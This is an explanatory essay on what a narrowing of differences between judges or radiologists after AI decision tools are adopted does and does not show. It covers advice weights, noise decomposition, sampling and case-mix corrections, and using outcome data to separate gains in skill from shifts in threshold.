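# What a drop in variance between deciders after AI adoption does and does not show

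## What variance between deciders is and how an AI tool can shrink it

Judges, radiologists, caseworkers and others who do the same job often decide similar cases differently. A decider is the person who makes the final decision on a case, and between-decider variance measures how much deciders' decision rates differ when they face comparable cases. Its square root is the standard deviation (SD) between deciders. The differences can be large. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes how criminologists in New Jersey in 1932 compared judges who had received convicted defendants at random. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of them and the most lenient 33.6%. The same criminologists described an experiment in which over a hundred mathematics teachers graded the same exam and gave it marks from 28 to 92.

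AI tools now advise many of these people. Some tools give a score, which is a prediction, such as the chance that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Others add a recommendation to take some action, such as releasing the defendant. Decisions often become more alike once people start using a tool. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a test on children with a brittle-bone disease, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, agreement among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61.

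Several different processes can produce a drop in variance between deciders after AI adoption, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether the change is good or bad. More than one of these processes can be at work in the same courthouse or hospital.

### Why random assignment matters

Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants and a colleague releases 60%. The gap might come entirely from their cases, if the first mostly sees shoplifters and the second mostly sees burglars. Random assignment rules this out because it gives every judge the same mix of charges, criminal records and anything unrecorded, apart from differences due to chance.

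Chyn and colleagues define a judge's propensity as the share of all defendants the judge would detain if assigned every case. Nobody can observe this directly, but when cases are randomly assigned, each judge's cases are a fair sample of all cases. The judge's detention rate therefore estimates the judge's propensity, and the difference between two judges' rates estimates the difference between their propensities.

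Some institutions assign cases to deciders by lot, for fairness. In others, shift rotation makes the assignment nearly random, as *Leniency Designs* (2025) notes of this family of studies. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) used 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US veterans' health service, where the choice of radiologist depends largely on who is on shift and available when the patient arrives. They checked that the patient characteristics most closely tied to missed pneumonia did little to predict which radiologist a patient got. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

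The method fails if certain judges specialise in certain crimes or always sit at certain hours. If a court randomises only within a category, such as felonies, judges have to be compared within that category. If cases aren't randomly assigned at all, an organisation can give several people the same files and compare their answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this a noise audit, and in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* he recommends it for people in interchangeable jobs, such as emergency doctors or federal judges.

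Random assignment shows that deciders differ. It leaves open why. Chyn and colleagues model a judge who estimates each defendant's risk of misconduct and detains anyone above a threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the decision switches. The threshold comes from the judge's own view of the stakes:

threshold = b / (a + b + c)

Here a is the harm of releasing someone who then misbehaves, b is the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved, and c is the benefit of detaining someone who would have misbehaved. With c set to zero for simplicity, a judge who finds the two mistakes equally bad detains anyone whose risk of misbehaving is above 50%, while a judge who finds a wrongful release three times as bad as a wrongful detention detains anyone above 25%, and so detains more people.

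Deciders differ in skill as well as in thresholds, where skill is how well they rank cases by the outcome that matters. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If all radiologists ranked the X-rays equally well and differed only in their thresholds, those who flagged more patients should have missed fewer sick ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. An AI tool could therefore bring decision rates together by changing deciders' preferences or their skill, or without changing either.

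### Three things that people call inconsistency

In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein split the unwanted variation in professional judgment into three parts. Level noise is the difference in average severity between judges. Pattern noise is disagreement between judges about which defendants deserve tougher treatment. Occasion noise is day-to-day variation within a single judge, who may see the same file differently when tired or in a hurry.

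Comparing decision rates shows differences in severity and very little else. Two judges who each release 70 of the same 100 defendants have identical rates, but if they detain entirely different people, they disagree on 60 defendants.

According to *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to radiation oncology, total noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, with day-to-day variation counted as part of pattern noise. If judges' severity has an SD of 8 points on a 100-point scale and their other disagreements have an SD of 15, total noise is 17. Halving the severity SD to 4 only reduces total noise to 15.5. A court could therefore report that its judges' release rates had converged sharply while the judges still disagreed about individual defendants almost as much as before.

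Disagreement over particular cases is often the biggest part of the variance. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the county that includes Houston. When they matched similar cases, they found that the same magistrate ruled the same way on both 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, which looks like a difference of principle about young people. Some of the matched cases were less similar than they appeared, so the 76% is not a pure measure of day-to-day variation. The researchers matched cases on court records, and when they read the files behind a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain, they found clerical errors, charges from other counties and details raised at the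 hearing that the data lacked.

The pattern also appears outside courts. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) reports that ratings of scientific papers depended more on who was rating than on which paper was being rated. Much of the variation between raters came from weighing the same features differently.

The agreement statistics that radiologists report combine all three parts, so they can change even when decision rates do not. A tool can also leave one part unchanged. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, individual readers were about as consistent with themselves with the AI (0.584) as without it (0.573).

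### A court with 20 judges

In an invented court, 20 judges each decide 500 randomly assigned cases before the court adopts a risk score and another 500 afterwards. The mean release rate is 70% in both periods, but the standard deviation of the judges' release rates falls from 8 percentage points to 4, so the variance falls from 64 to 16.

For a defendant, this is a real change. Before the score, being sent to a judge one SD more lenient than average rather than one SD harsher raised the chance of release by 16 points, from 62% to 78%. Afterwards the difference is 8 points. Between-decider variance measures exactly this, how much it matters who decides. (How much it matters that humans decide at all is a separate quantity: 20 judges who all departed from the tool in the same way would show no variance and a good deal of influence.)

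Assume for now that the drop is real, and that no change in the mix of cases or in the counting produced it. A simple model shows how a tool could bring it about:

final judgment = (1 − w) × own judgment + w × tool's advice

The advice weight w is the share of the final judgment that comes from the tool. It is 0 if the decider ignores the tool and 1 if the decider copies it. If a judge would have put a defendant's risk at 40%, the tool puts it at 20% and the judge settles on 30%, then w is 0.5.

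The model has to be adapted slightly for yes-or-no decisions. One way to do this comes from the 2025 simulations in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, which give each judge a default decision and a probability of following the tool. If w is that probability, and it does not depend on the case, a judge's new release rate is (1 − w) times the old rate plus w times the rate at which the tool would release people.

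Suppose now that every judge has a w of 0.5 and that following the tool exactly would mean releasing 70% of defendants. The judge who used to release 78% moves to 74%, and the judge who used to release 62% moves to 66%. Every judge's distance from 70% halves, so the SD falls from 8 to 4. In general, giving every judge the same w multiplies the SD by (1 − w).

That calculation does not depend on the tool's accuracy. A machine that ignored the defendant and recommended release at random in 70% of cases would also halve the SD between judges if they gave its advice half the weight. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, make the same point about a price-estimating tool, which "trivially" makes people more consistent if it steers them towards its advice.

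### Unequal weights

The halving depends on everyone giving the advice the same weight. Suppose the tool is more lenient than the bench and would release 90% of defendants. Judges who follow it move up towards 90% and judges who ignore it stay put, so the tool can open a gap that was not there before. If a judge's weight has nothing to do with how severe that judge was to begin with, the new variance is

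average of (1 − w)² × old variance + variance of w × (tool's rate − old mean rate)²

The table applies this to the 20 judges, whose SD starts at 8. The average weight is 0.5 in every row.

| Advice weights | SD if the tool would release 70% | SD if the tool would release 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 for half the judges, 0.8 for the other half | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| 0 for half the judges, 1 for the other half | 5.7 | 11.5 |

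In the bottom right corner, the court has become less consistent after adopting a tool, even though the tool itself is perfectly consistent. Consistency falls further if the lenient judges are the ones who readily accept a lenient tool.

Real judges seem to differ this much. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges with high follow rates released over three times as many defendants as those with low rates. These figures are consistent with judges giving the advice unequal weight, but they don't prove it, because they only measure agreement. A lenient judge who would have released the defendant anyway counts as following the recommendation even with a w of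 zero.

Laboratory studies can measure w properly because they record what people thought before they saw the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite an average of about 0.3 across earlier research, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own first estimates. They gave the AI more weight under time pressure, and the more experienced pathologists relied on it less. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting task.

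A w of 0.5 is therefore realistic for an experiment but may be high for a courtroom. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice. They concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them, meaning that the final decision departs from the tool's recommendation.

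The model also assumes that a decider uses the same w on every case. This matches how participants behaved in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. When they forecast demand for 20 products, they tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they had useful private information. A decider should give the tool less weight when they have useful information that it lacks, and using a constant weight raised participants' prediction error by 20% to 61%.

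Outside the laboratory, once the score is on the screen, nobody records what the judge would have thought without it, so we cannot calculate w directly from court files. Even if we knew w, we would not know why the judge had settled on it.

### Five explanations for the drop

The tool's advice may be closer to the truth than most deciders' own judgments, so that those who use it converge because they are moving toward the right answer. In the model, this gain in accuracy means that the error in the final judgment shrinks as w rises from zero.

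Anchoring is the tendency to stay near a number because one has seen it, whether or not it is informative. It keeps w higher than the tool's accuracy warrants, and w does not drop on the cases the tool gets wrong.

Defensive conformity is agreeing with the recommendation out of fear of blame, since a judge faces less blame for a bad outcome when the recommendation matched the decision. The judge's private estimate of the risk need not change, and w rises only when the judge decides.

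Lost skill means that deciders who have relied on the tool for a long time become worse at the job without it. This worsens the "own judgment" term, and w then gradually rises because deciders have less judgment of their own to weigh against the advice.

A mandate is a rule that requires judges to agree with the tool or makes disagreeing more work. It pushes w towards 1 in the cases it covers, whatever the judge believes.

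There is field evidence that something other than information moves judges, and fear of blame may be part of it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where judges already had risk predictions when a June 2011 policy added a recommendation of no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The recommendations alone raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The risk predictions had not changed, so better information cannot be the reason. Albright interprets the increase as a sign that a recommendation takes some of the blame off the judge. The result is consistent with that, though judges might also have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

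Mandates are easier to document because somebody has to write them down. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic control and judicial conformity* (2026) describes Chinese courts where software flags draft judgments that depart from earlier rulings, and the judge must then justify the departure to the court's leadership before continuing.

Better accuracy is a result, whereas the other four are causes. A judge who copies a good tool purely out of fear will make better decisions, and so will a judge who is required to obey one. So improved accuracy does not rule out anchoring, fear, lost skill or a mandate, and finding one of those does not show that accuracy suffered.

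In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, accuracy and agreement increased together. They asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. During the review, some people saw a statistical model's prediction beside each estimate. They revised about 67% of their estimates, compared with 29% for people who reviewed theirs unaided. On average, the answers of those who saw the predictions ended up $104,863 closer to the true prices and $122,188 closer to the group's average answer. Because the model was accurate, people would have improved whether they copied its predictions blindly or weighed them carefully.

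In the brittle-bone study, five or more of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. This hints that readers may converge without copying the AI. But the count covers only the occasions on which most readers disagreed with the AI, so it doesn't show how often they went along with it when it was wrong.

### Two quick readings

Many people who see the SD fall from 8 to 4 will call it a success. Sibony and Sunstein call noise "a source of error as well as injustice". In their view, a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. They cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. Reducing variability is also one of the aims of exploring AI for breast screening, according to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*.

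The mathematical basis for this view is that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, so less noise means less error if bias stays the same. If the tool adds bias, error can fall or rise. For example, forecasters with no average bias whose estimates scatter with an SD of 8 points have a squared error of 64. If they adopt a tool that is always 10 points too high and give its estimates a weight of 0.5, their noise falls to 4 and their bias rises to 5. The squared error drops to 41, so even this rather poor tool helps. If the tool is 16 points too high, their bias rises to 8 and the squared error to 80, so they agree with one another far more but are further from the truth. Sibony and Sunstein themselves warn that an algorithm trained on biased data may add bias while it removes noise.

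Other people see the same fall in variance as a loss of human control. According to the University of Cologne account, alerts and compulsory justifications create "a presumption against independent reasoning", and court authorities, rather than the law, often define which earlier cases count as similar. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* quotes a Chinese law professor who warns of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". On this view, a judge's departures from the average are part of the job. Someone has to decide whether a defendant's youth is a reason for mercy. If a court's judges have stopped disagreeing about that, the court may have handed the question to whoever built or configured the software, even if its decisions have improved by every available measure.

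## Checking that the drop is a real convergence

The SD between judges can fall in a court's records even when no judge has moved closer to any other. The judges may have heard more cases than before, released nearly everyone, received a different mix of defendants or lost their most extreme colleagues. It makes sense to rule out these explanations before asking why the judges converged.

Many of the methods for this check come from studies of a sentencing reform unrelated to AI. In November 1987, the US federal courts began to use guidelines that confined judges to narrow ranges of prison terms, and researchers then argued for a decade about whether judges had become more alike. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) studied 77,201 cases from 26 court offices and found that two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17% of the average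 sentence in 1986–87 and by about 11% in 1988–93. To get these estimates, they had to deal with most of the problems below.

### Chance

A judge's release rate is an estimate that gets more precise as the judge hears more cases. If the true rate is p and the judge hears n cases, the typical error is

sampling error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a judge's true release rate is 70%, chance gives the observed rate a standard deviation (SD) of about 2 percentage points with 500 cases and 4.6 points with 100. So if 20 identical judges heard 100 cases each, their release rates would still have an SD of about 4.6 points.

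Sampling variance adds to the true variance, so a change in caseloads changes the raw spread. Suppose the true SD between judges is 4 points throughout, but each judge heard 100 cases before the tool arrived and 500 afterwards. The raw SD falls from 6.1 to 4.5 points even though no judge's behavior has changed.

The simplest correction is to subtract the sampling variance from the raw variance. A more careful method is to fit a random-effects model, which estimates the spread of the judges' true rates directly. In the invented court of 20 judges with 500 cases each per period, subtraction reduces the SDs from 8 and 4 to 7.7 and 3.4, so the drop remains.

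The correction matters more for prison terms, which vary widely from case to case. In the raw data for 1986–87, two judges in the same office seemed to differ by about 31% of the average sentence. When Anderson and colleagues simulated offices with identical judges, the apparent difference was still about 24%. Their random-effects estimate was the 17% given above.

They also warn that finding a statistically significant difference between judges before a reform and none afterwards does not show that the judges converged, because a smaller sample in the second period could produce the same result. Showing convergence requires testing the change itself, which in their study was a fall of about 6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.

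An unusual baseline can also mislead. Among judges who served in both periods, the estimated difference rose from 16% in 1982–83 to 21% in 1984–85, before the guidelines existed. Using 1984–85 as the baseline would have overstated the later fall. Plotting several earlier periods helps avoid this error.

### Rates near 0% or 100%

If a tool makes the whole bench more lenient, the SD can fall simply because release rates cannot go above 100%.

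In a simple model, defendants' estimated risk follows a bell curve and each judge releases everyone below a personal threshold, measured in SDs of estimated risk. A judge who releases 70% of defendants has a threshold about 0.52 SDs above the average risk, and a judge who releases 90% has one about 1.28 above it. If the average judge releases 70% and release rates have an SD of 8 percentage points, the thresholds have an SD of about 0.23.

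If every judge's threshold rises by the same amount until the average release rate is 90%, the SD of their release rates falls from 8 points to about 4, even though their thresholds are exactly as far apart as before. The SD falls because fewer defendants have risks near the new thresholds. Moving a threshold by 0.1 changes the release rate by about 3.5 points when the rate is 70%, but by only about 1.8 points when it is 90%.

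| | Average release rate 70% | Average release rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| SD of thresholds | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Release rate of a judge one SD harsher than average | 62% | 85% |
| Release rate of a judge one SD more lenient than average | 77% | 93% |
| SD of release rates | 8 points | about 4 points |

Whether the choice of judge matters less now depends on how the difference is measured. The gap in the chance of release has halved, but the harsher judge now detains about 2.2 times as many people as the lenient one, up from about 1.7 times.

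The sentencing data have a milder version of the same problem. The average sentence rose from 29 months to 35 between the two periods. The difference between two typical judges fell by about a third as a percentage of the average sentence, from 17% to 11%, but by only a fifth in months, from 4.9 to 3.9.

In the invented court, the average release rate stayed at 70%, so the ceiling cannot explain the drop in variance. Real tools often change the average, as Kentucky's recommendations did.

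### Changes in the cases

Judges disagree more about some kinds of case than others, so the spread between them shrinks if the kinds they agree on become more common, even if the judges themselves don't change. Between 1982–83 and 1992–93, drug offences grew from 21% to 33% of the federal caseload that Anderson and colleagues studied. To test whether this explained the drop, they reweighted every judge's cases to match the office's mix of offences in 1986–87. The difference between two judges who served in both periods then fell from 16% in 1986–87 to 8% in 1988–89, compared with 18% to 8% without the reweighting. The change in offences therefore did not account for the convergence.

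Reweighting assumes that case labels mean the same thing before and after the change. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, point out that if a reform changes plea bargaining, people convicted of drug possession may include more traffickers than before. They also describe a bias in early evaluations, including one in which a judge compared guideline and non-guideline cases sentenced in 1989. The guideline cases all involved recent offences, so they over-represented crimes that courts process quickly, such as drug trafficking. Data from the first few months after an AI tool's launch could be skewed in the same way.

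Another mistake is to define comparable cases by the tool's own score. The commission that wrote the guidelines did something similar when it grouped cases by the factors used in the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues objected that its finding of less disparity merely confirmed that sentences now followed the guidelines more closely.

Assignment can also stop being random between the two periods, for example if a court starts sending high-score defendants to a specialist judge. One check is to compare the mix of offences across judges within each office and period. Anderson and colleagues ran 606 such tests on the offices they kept. The average p-value was 0.49, very close to the 0.5 that random assignment would produce. They also interviewed court clerks about how cases were assigned. The statistical screen flagged all four otherwise eligible offices where they had learned from interviews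 that assignment was not random.

AI tools can also change the SD by settling some cases before any human sees them. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants in the invented court, all 20 judges would release the same 40 and differ only on the other 60. If software releases those 40 automatically, the SD among the cases left to the judges rises from 8 points to 13. If the software instead settles a random half of the 60 contested cases, and the files still list them under the assigned judge's name, the SD across all 100 falls from 8 points to 4. Defendants' outcomes then depend less on which judge they get, but the judges have not changed how they decide.

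The remedy is to define the set of cases before the tool acts, for example as everyone arrested, and to calculate the spread between deciders both with and without the cases that software settled. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* gives the general rule that whether a case enters the data must not depend on which judge received it. The same caution applies if discretion has moved to other officials, such as prosecutors.

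### Changes in who decides

Suppose the 20 judges' release rates average 70%, with an SD of 8 percentage points. Two of the judges release 50% and 90% of defendants, and the other 18 are closer to the average. If those two retire and their replacements both release 70%, the SD falls to 4.9 points, even though the other 18 judges' rates haven't changed.

Comparing the same people before and after removes this effect. The federal data allowed this comparison because between 75% and 86% of the judges in any two-year period also appeared in the next one. The results depended on the years chosen. From 1986–87 to 1988–89, the difference between two continuing judges fell from 18% to 8%. When Anderson and colleagues skipped 1988 as a transition year and used 1989–90, it fell only from 17% to 13%, which chance alone could explain. They called this their most conservative estimate.

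Continuing judges also gain experience, which may change their decisions even without a tool. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) found that Canadian judges who handled refugee appeals became much more consistent as they gained experience, with the largest gains in their first year. If a court hired many judges shortly before it adopted a tool, it should repeat the comparison without those judges.

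### Equal rates, different people

The checks so far concern decision rates, which can match even when judges release different people. Fischman shows how to calculate the range of possible disagreement. If two judges release shares p and q of the same defendants, they must disagree on at least the difference between p and q, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. Two judges who release 62% and 78% therefore disagree on between 16% and 60% of cases. If they converge to 66% and 74%, the minimum falls to 8% but the maximum stays at 60%.

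Finding out where the judges fall in that range requires comparing their decisions on the same cases. The table shows three possible results when two judges read the same 100 files and each release 70 people.

| | Identical choices | Unrelated choices | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Only judge A releases | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Only judge B releases | 0 | 21 | 30 |
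| Both detain | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Total disagreements | 0 | 42 | 60 |

The middle column shows that two judges who picked at random which files to release would still agree on 58 of the 100. If each released a random 90% of the files, they would agree on 82. Agreement, like the SD, can therefore seem to improve just because the average release rate has moved towards 100%.

Experiments in which judges sentence the same defendants suggest that comparing their average severity can miss much of their disagreement. Hofer and colleagues describe a study in which federal judges received the same reports on 20 defendants. Most of the judges were about equally severe on average but disagreed widely about which defendants deserved the tougher sentences. In a later study of 264 federal judges, overall severity explained 21% of the variance in prison terms, and disagreement about particular kinds of case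 explained more. The sentences were hypothetical and based on paper files, which may exaggerate disagreement in routine cases.

Real cases also sometimes get a second reading. In Canada's Federal Court, one judge decides whether a refugee claimant has an arguable case, and a second judge then hears those who pass. If two first-stage judges pass the same share of claimants but one judge's claimants succeed more often at the second stage, that judge is better at picking strong cases. Norris used this pattern to estimate that judges with equal approval rates disagree on 13% of all claimants. Because they approve few claimants, this means an equally severe colleague would reject 58% of the average judge's approvals.

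Evidence from appeal panels, where several judges vote on the same case, is less worrying. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* describes a typical pair of judges in São Paulo who voted the same way in 83% of their shared cases. One was stricter in 14% and the other in 3%, so the difference in their overall rates reflected most of their disagreement. But panel members may influence one another, and judges who sit alone could well disagree more.

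Where no two judges see the same case, an analyst can check whether the judges' ranking by leniency changes between groups of defendants. If judges differ only in overall severity, the judge who is most lenient overall should also be the most lenient toward every type of defendant. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) tests this on eight bail magistrates and rejects it. The groups that broke the pattern included Black defendants charged with robbery, simple assault or theft.

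A court can pass this kind of test even if its judges disagree. Sigstad ran a similar test on the São Paulo votes after hiding which votes belonged to the same case. The votes passed, because judges who were strict on one type of crime also tended to be strict on the others. Yet in 35% of the cases, at least one judge had been more lenient than a colleague who was usually the more lenient of the two.

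An analyst can also borrow a limit on how much judges disagree from courts that do have panels, as *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) does for bail judges in New York City. This assumes that the two sets of judges are alike. Another method is to build a model of each judge from past decisions and run all the models on the same cases.

### What to report

A study should report the SD in both percentage points and thresholds, with sampling error removed from each. In the invented court, the SD falls from 7.7 points to 3.4, and from about 0.22 to 0.10 on the threshold scale. Both fall by the same proportion because the average release rate does not change. When the average does change and the two scales give different results, readers need to see both.

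The main comparison should cover the judges who served in both periods and a set of cases fixed before the tool is used. Figures for the whole bench can go beside it, since defendants face whichever judges are serving at the time.

Case-level agreement also belongs in the report, next to the agreement expected by chance at the same release rates. Measuring it takes planning, because pairs of judges need to read the same files before the tool is introduced. Judges who have used the tool for a year will not reliably decide old files the way they used to, even without the score.

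## Testing for better accuracy with outcome data

Judges who have really moved closer together may now be making better, worse or equally good decisions. Agreement figures don't show which, because they leave out what the defendants went on to do. An analyst can use outcome data to find out, as long as they separate changes in the judges' skill from changes in their thresholds.

### Skill and thresholds

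Two rates are enough to distinguish greater strictness from better accuracy. In bail decisions, a judge's true positive rate is the share detained among defendants who would misbehave if released. The false positive rate is the share detained among defendants who would behave. A judge who only becomes stricter raises both rates, but one who gets better at ranking defendants by risk can raise the true positive rate without raising the false positive rate.

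The table follows an invented judge who decides 1,000 cases. If released, 300 of these defendants would misbehave.

| | Before the tool | Stricter, same skill | More skilled, same detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have misbehaved | 150 | 180 | 180 |
| Detained, would have behaved | 150 | 207 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 30% | 17% |
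| Correct decisions | 70% | 67% | 76% |

The middle column assumes that the judge's risk estimates follow a bell curve in each group of defendants. This judge catches more of the people who would misbehave, but only by detaining more people overall, including more who would not misbehave. The share of correct decisions falls from 70% to 67% even though the judge ranks defendants exactly as well as before, so a change of threshold can look like a loss of skill in a plain accuracy figure.

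A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's true positive rate against their false positive rate at every possible threshold. A judge who changes threshold moves along the curve, while a judge who gains skill moves to a higher one. ROC curves always slope upwards, so if the true positive rate rises and the false positive rate falls, the judge must have gained skill. If both rates rise, the analyst needs to know the curve's shape to tell whether skill improved, and usually has to assume it.

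### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Nobody could fill in that table from court records, because they can't show whether detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. Misconduct on bail is a selectively observed outcome, one we can observe only after one of the possible decisions. Pneumonia raises the same problem, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

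Court records do contain two useful quantities. One is the judge's detention rate. The other is the miss rate, the share of all the judge's defendants who were released and then misbehaved. Chan and colleagues show that one more number completes the table. This is the prevalence, the share of all defendants who would misbehave if released. With everything expressed as a share of all cases,

true positives = prevalence − miss rate

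false positives = detention rate − true positives

Random assignment gives every judge the same prevalence, so there is only one unknown for the whole court. If a judge released everybody, that judge's miss rate would equal the prevalence. Real courts rarely have such a judge, but the most lenient judge's decisions still limit what the prevalence can be. Suppose this judge detains 14% of defendants, and another 22% are released and misbehave. The prevalence must then be between 22%, if none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and 36%, if all of them would have.

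An analyst can get a single figure by extrapolating from the lenient judges to an imaginary judge who detains nobody, or by fitting a model of how judges decide. For pneumonia, Chan and colleagues calculated limits of 1.5% and 7.4% on the prevalence, and used a model to estimate it at 5.1%.

Comparing the same court before and after a tool arrives takes less information. If the prevalence stays the same, it cancels out:

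change in true positives = −(change in miss rate)

change in false positives = change in detention rate + change in miss rate

Suppose the judges detain 30% of defendants in both periods, and the miss rate falls from 15% to 12%. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges now correctly detain three more and wrongly detain three fewer, whatever the prevalence. The right-hand column of the table shows this case.

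The weak point is the assumption that the prevalence stayed the same. If the court also began texting reminders about hearings, fewer released defendants would fail to appear, and the miss rate would fall without any gain in skill. Random assignment does not solve this problem because it makes judges comparable only within the same period. Courts that did not adopt the tool can show how outcomes were changing anyway.

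### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan and colleagues applied these ideas to their chest X-ray data from the US veterans' health service, which covered about 4.7 million cases and 3,199 radiologists after exclusions. They counted a miss when a patient left the emergency department without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

Their main test does not require knowing the prevalence. If two radiologists are equally skilled and one diagnoses three more patients in every hundred, that radiologist must miss between zero and three fewer cases per hundred patients. So if all the radiologists are equally skilled, a line fitted to their miss rates, plotted against their diagnosis rates, must have a slope between −1 and 0.

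In the data, the slope was positive, meaning that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 1.8% at the 90th. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the 90th percentile of miss rates was 0.7 percentage points above the 10th. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that if two radiologists have comparable patients, the one with both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate must be less skilled.

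Some radiologists may have received sicker patients, which would raise both rates. But the slope was even steeper in the 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, and it stayed positive in all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics that Chan and colleagues adjusted for. Another weakness is that a miss counts only if the patient returns to a veterans' hospital and a doctor there recognises the pneumonia. The main findings held when the researchers included only heavy users of the veterans' health service, or counted only misses serious enough for a hospital admission.

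The same radiologists passed the standard test that compares leniency across groups, so an analyst without outcome data would have concluded that they differed only in how cautious they were.

To measure how much skill mattered, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist sees an imperfect signal of the patient's condition. The correlation between signal and condition, which measures skill, averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. Giving everyone average skill would remove 78% of the variation in miss rates and, as mentioned earlier, 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates. Giving everyone the same preferences would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on miss rates. So most of the difference in risk to patients between one radiologist and another came from skill. These percentages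 depend on the model's assumption of normal distributions, but the positive slope does not.

### Why equal rates can do harm

In the model, the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. That implies a threshold of 1 / (1 + 6.71), so the radiologist diagnoses anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above about 13%. Two radiologists can share this threshold and still diagnose very different numbers of patients.

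Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A skilled radiologist picks out 80 patients, of whom 48 are sick, and is nearly certain that the rest are healthy. A less skilled colleague can only narrow the possible cases to 200 patients, of whom 40 are sick. Each of the 200 has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is above the threshold for diagnosis, so the colleague diagnoses them all and misses ten cases. The colleague diagnoses more patients because the images leave the colleague unsure about more of them.

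Now suppose a hospital orders both radiologists to diagnose 8% of patients. The less skilled one has to choose 80 of the 200 without being able to tell them apart, and catches 16 sick patients on average. Unnecessary diagnoses fall from 160 to 64, but misses rise from 10 to 34. If a miss is seven times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, the total harm rises from 230 to 302, even though the hospital would see identical diagnosis rates.

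Chan and colleagues simulated this kind of rule for their radiologists, choosing the common diagnosis rate that did the least harm. The rule still made outcomes worse overall, because the extra misses outweighed the unnecessary diagnoses it prevented. Letting the rate vary with each radiologist's skill helped only slightly. Training the least skilled quarter up to the 25th percentile did much better than either rule. Combining the judgments of two radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, assuming their errors are independent.

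The result depends on how much weight a missed case is given. If society cared far less about missed pneumonia than radiologists do, a common rate could correct their excess caution and do more good than training. For the range of preferences that most of the radiologists held, training did more good.

An AI tool could have the same effect as the hospital's order. If radiologists feel pressure to match the tool's overall diagnosis rate but learn little from it about individual patients, the less skilled ones will give up the caution that protected their patients. This would show up as a narrower spread of diagnosis rates and a higher average miss rate.

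### Convergence removes the evidence

These methods depend on differences between deciders, so they work worst after a tool has made deciders alike. In the invented court of 20 judges, a judge two SDs more lenient than average detains 14% of defendants before the score arrives and 22% afterwards. If skill has not changed, the limits on prevalence widen from 22–36% to about 18–40%. For an average judge with a miss rate of 15%, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 32% to 58% before the score arrives, and from 17% to 63% afterwards.

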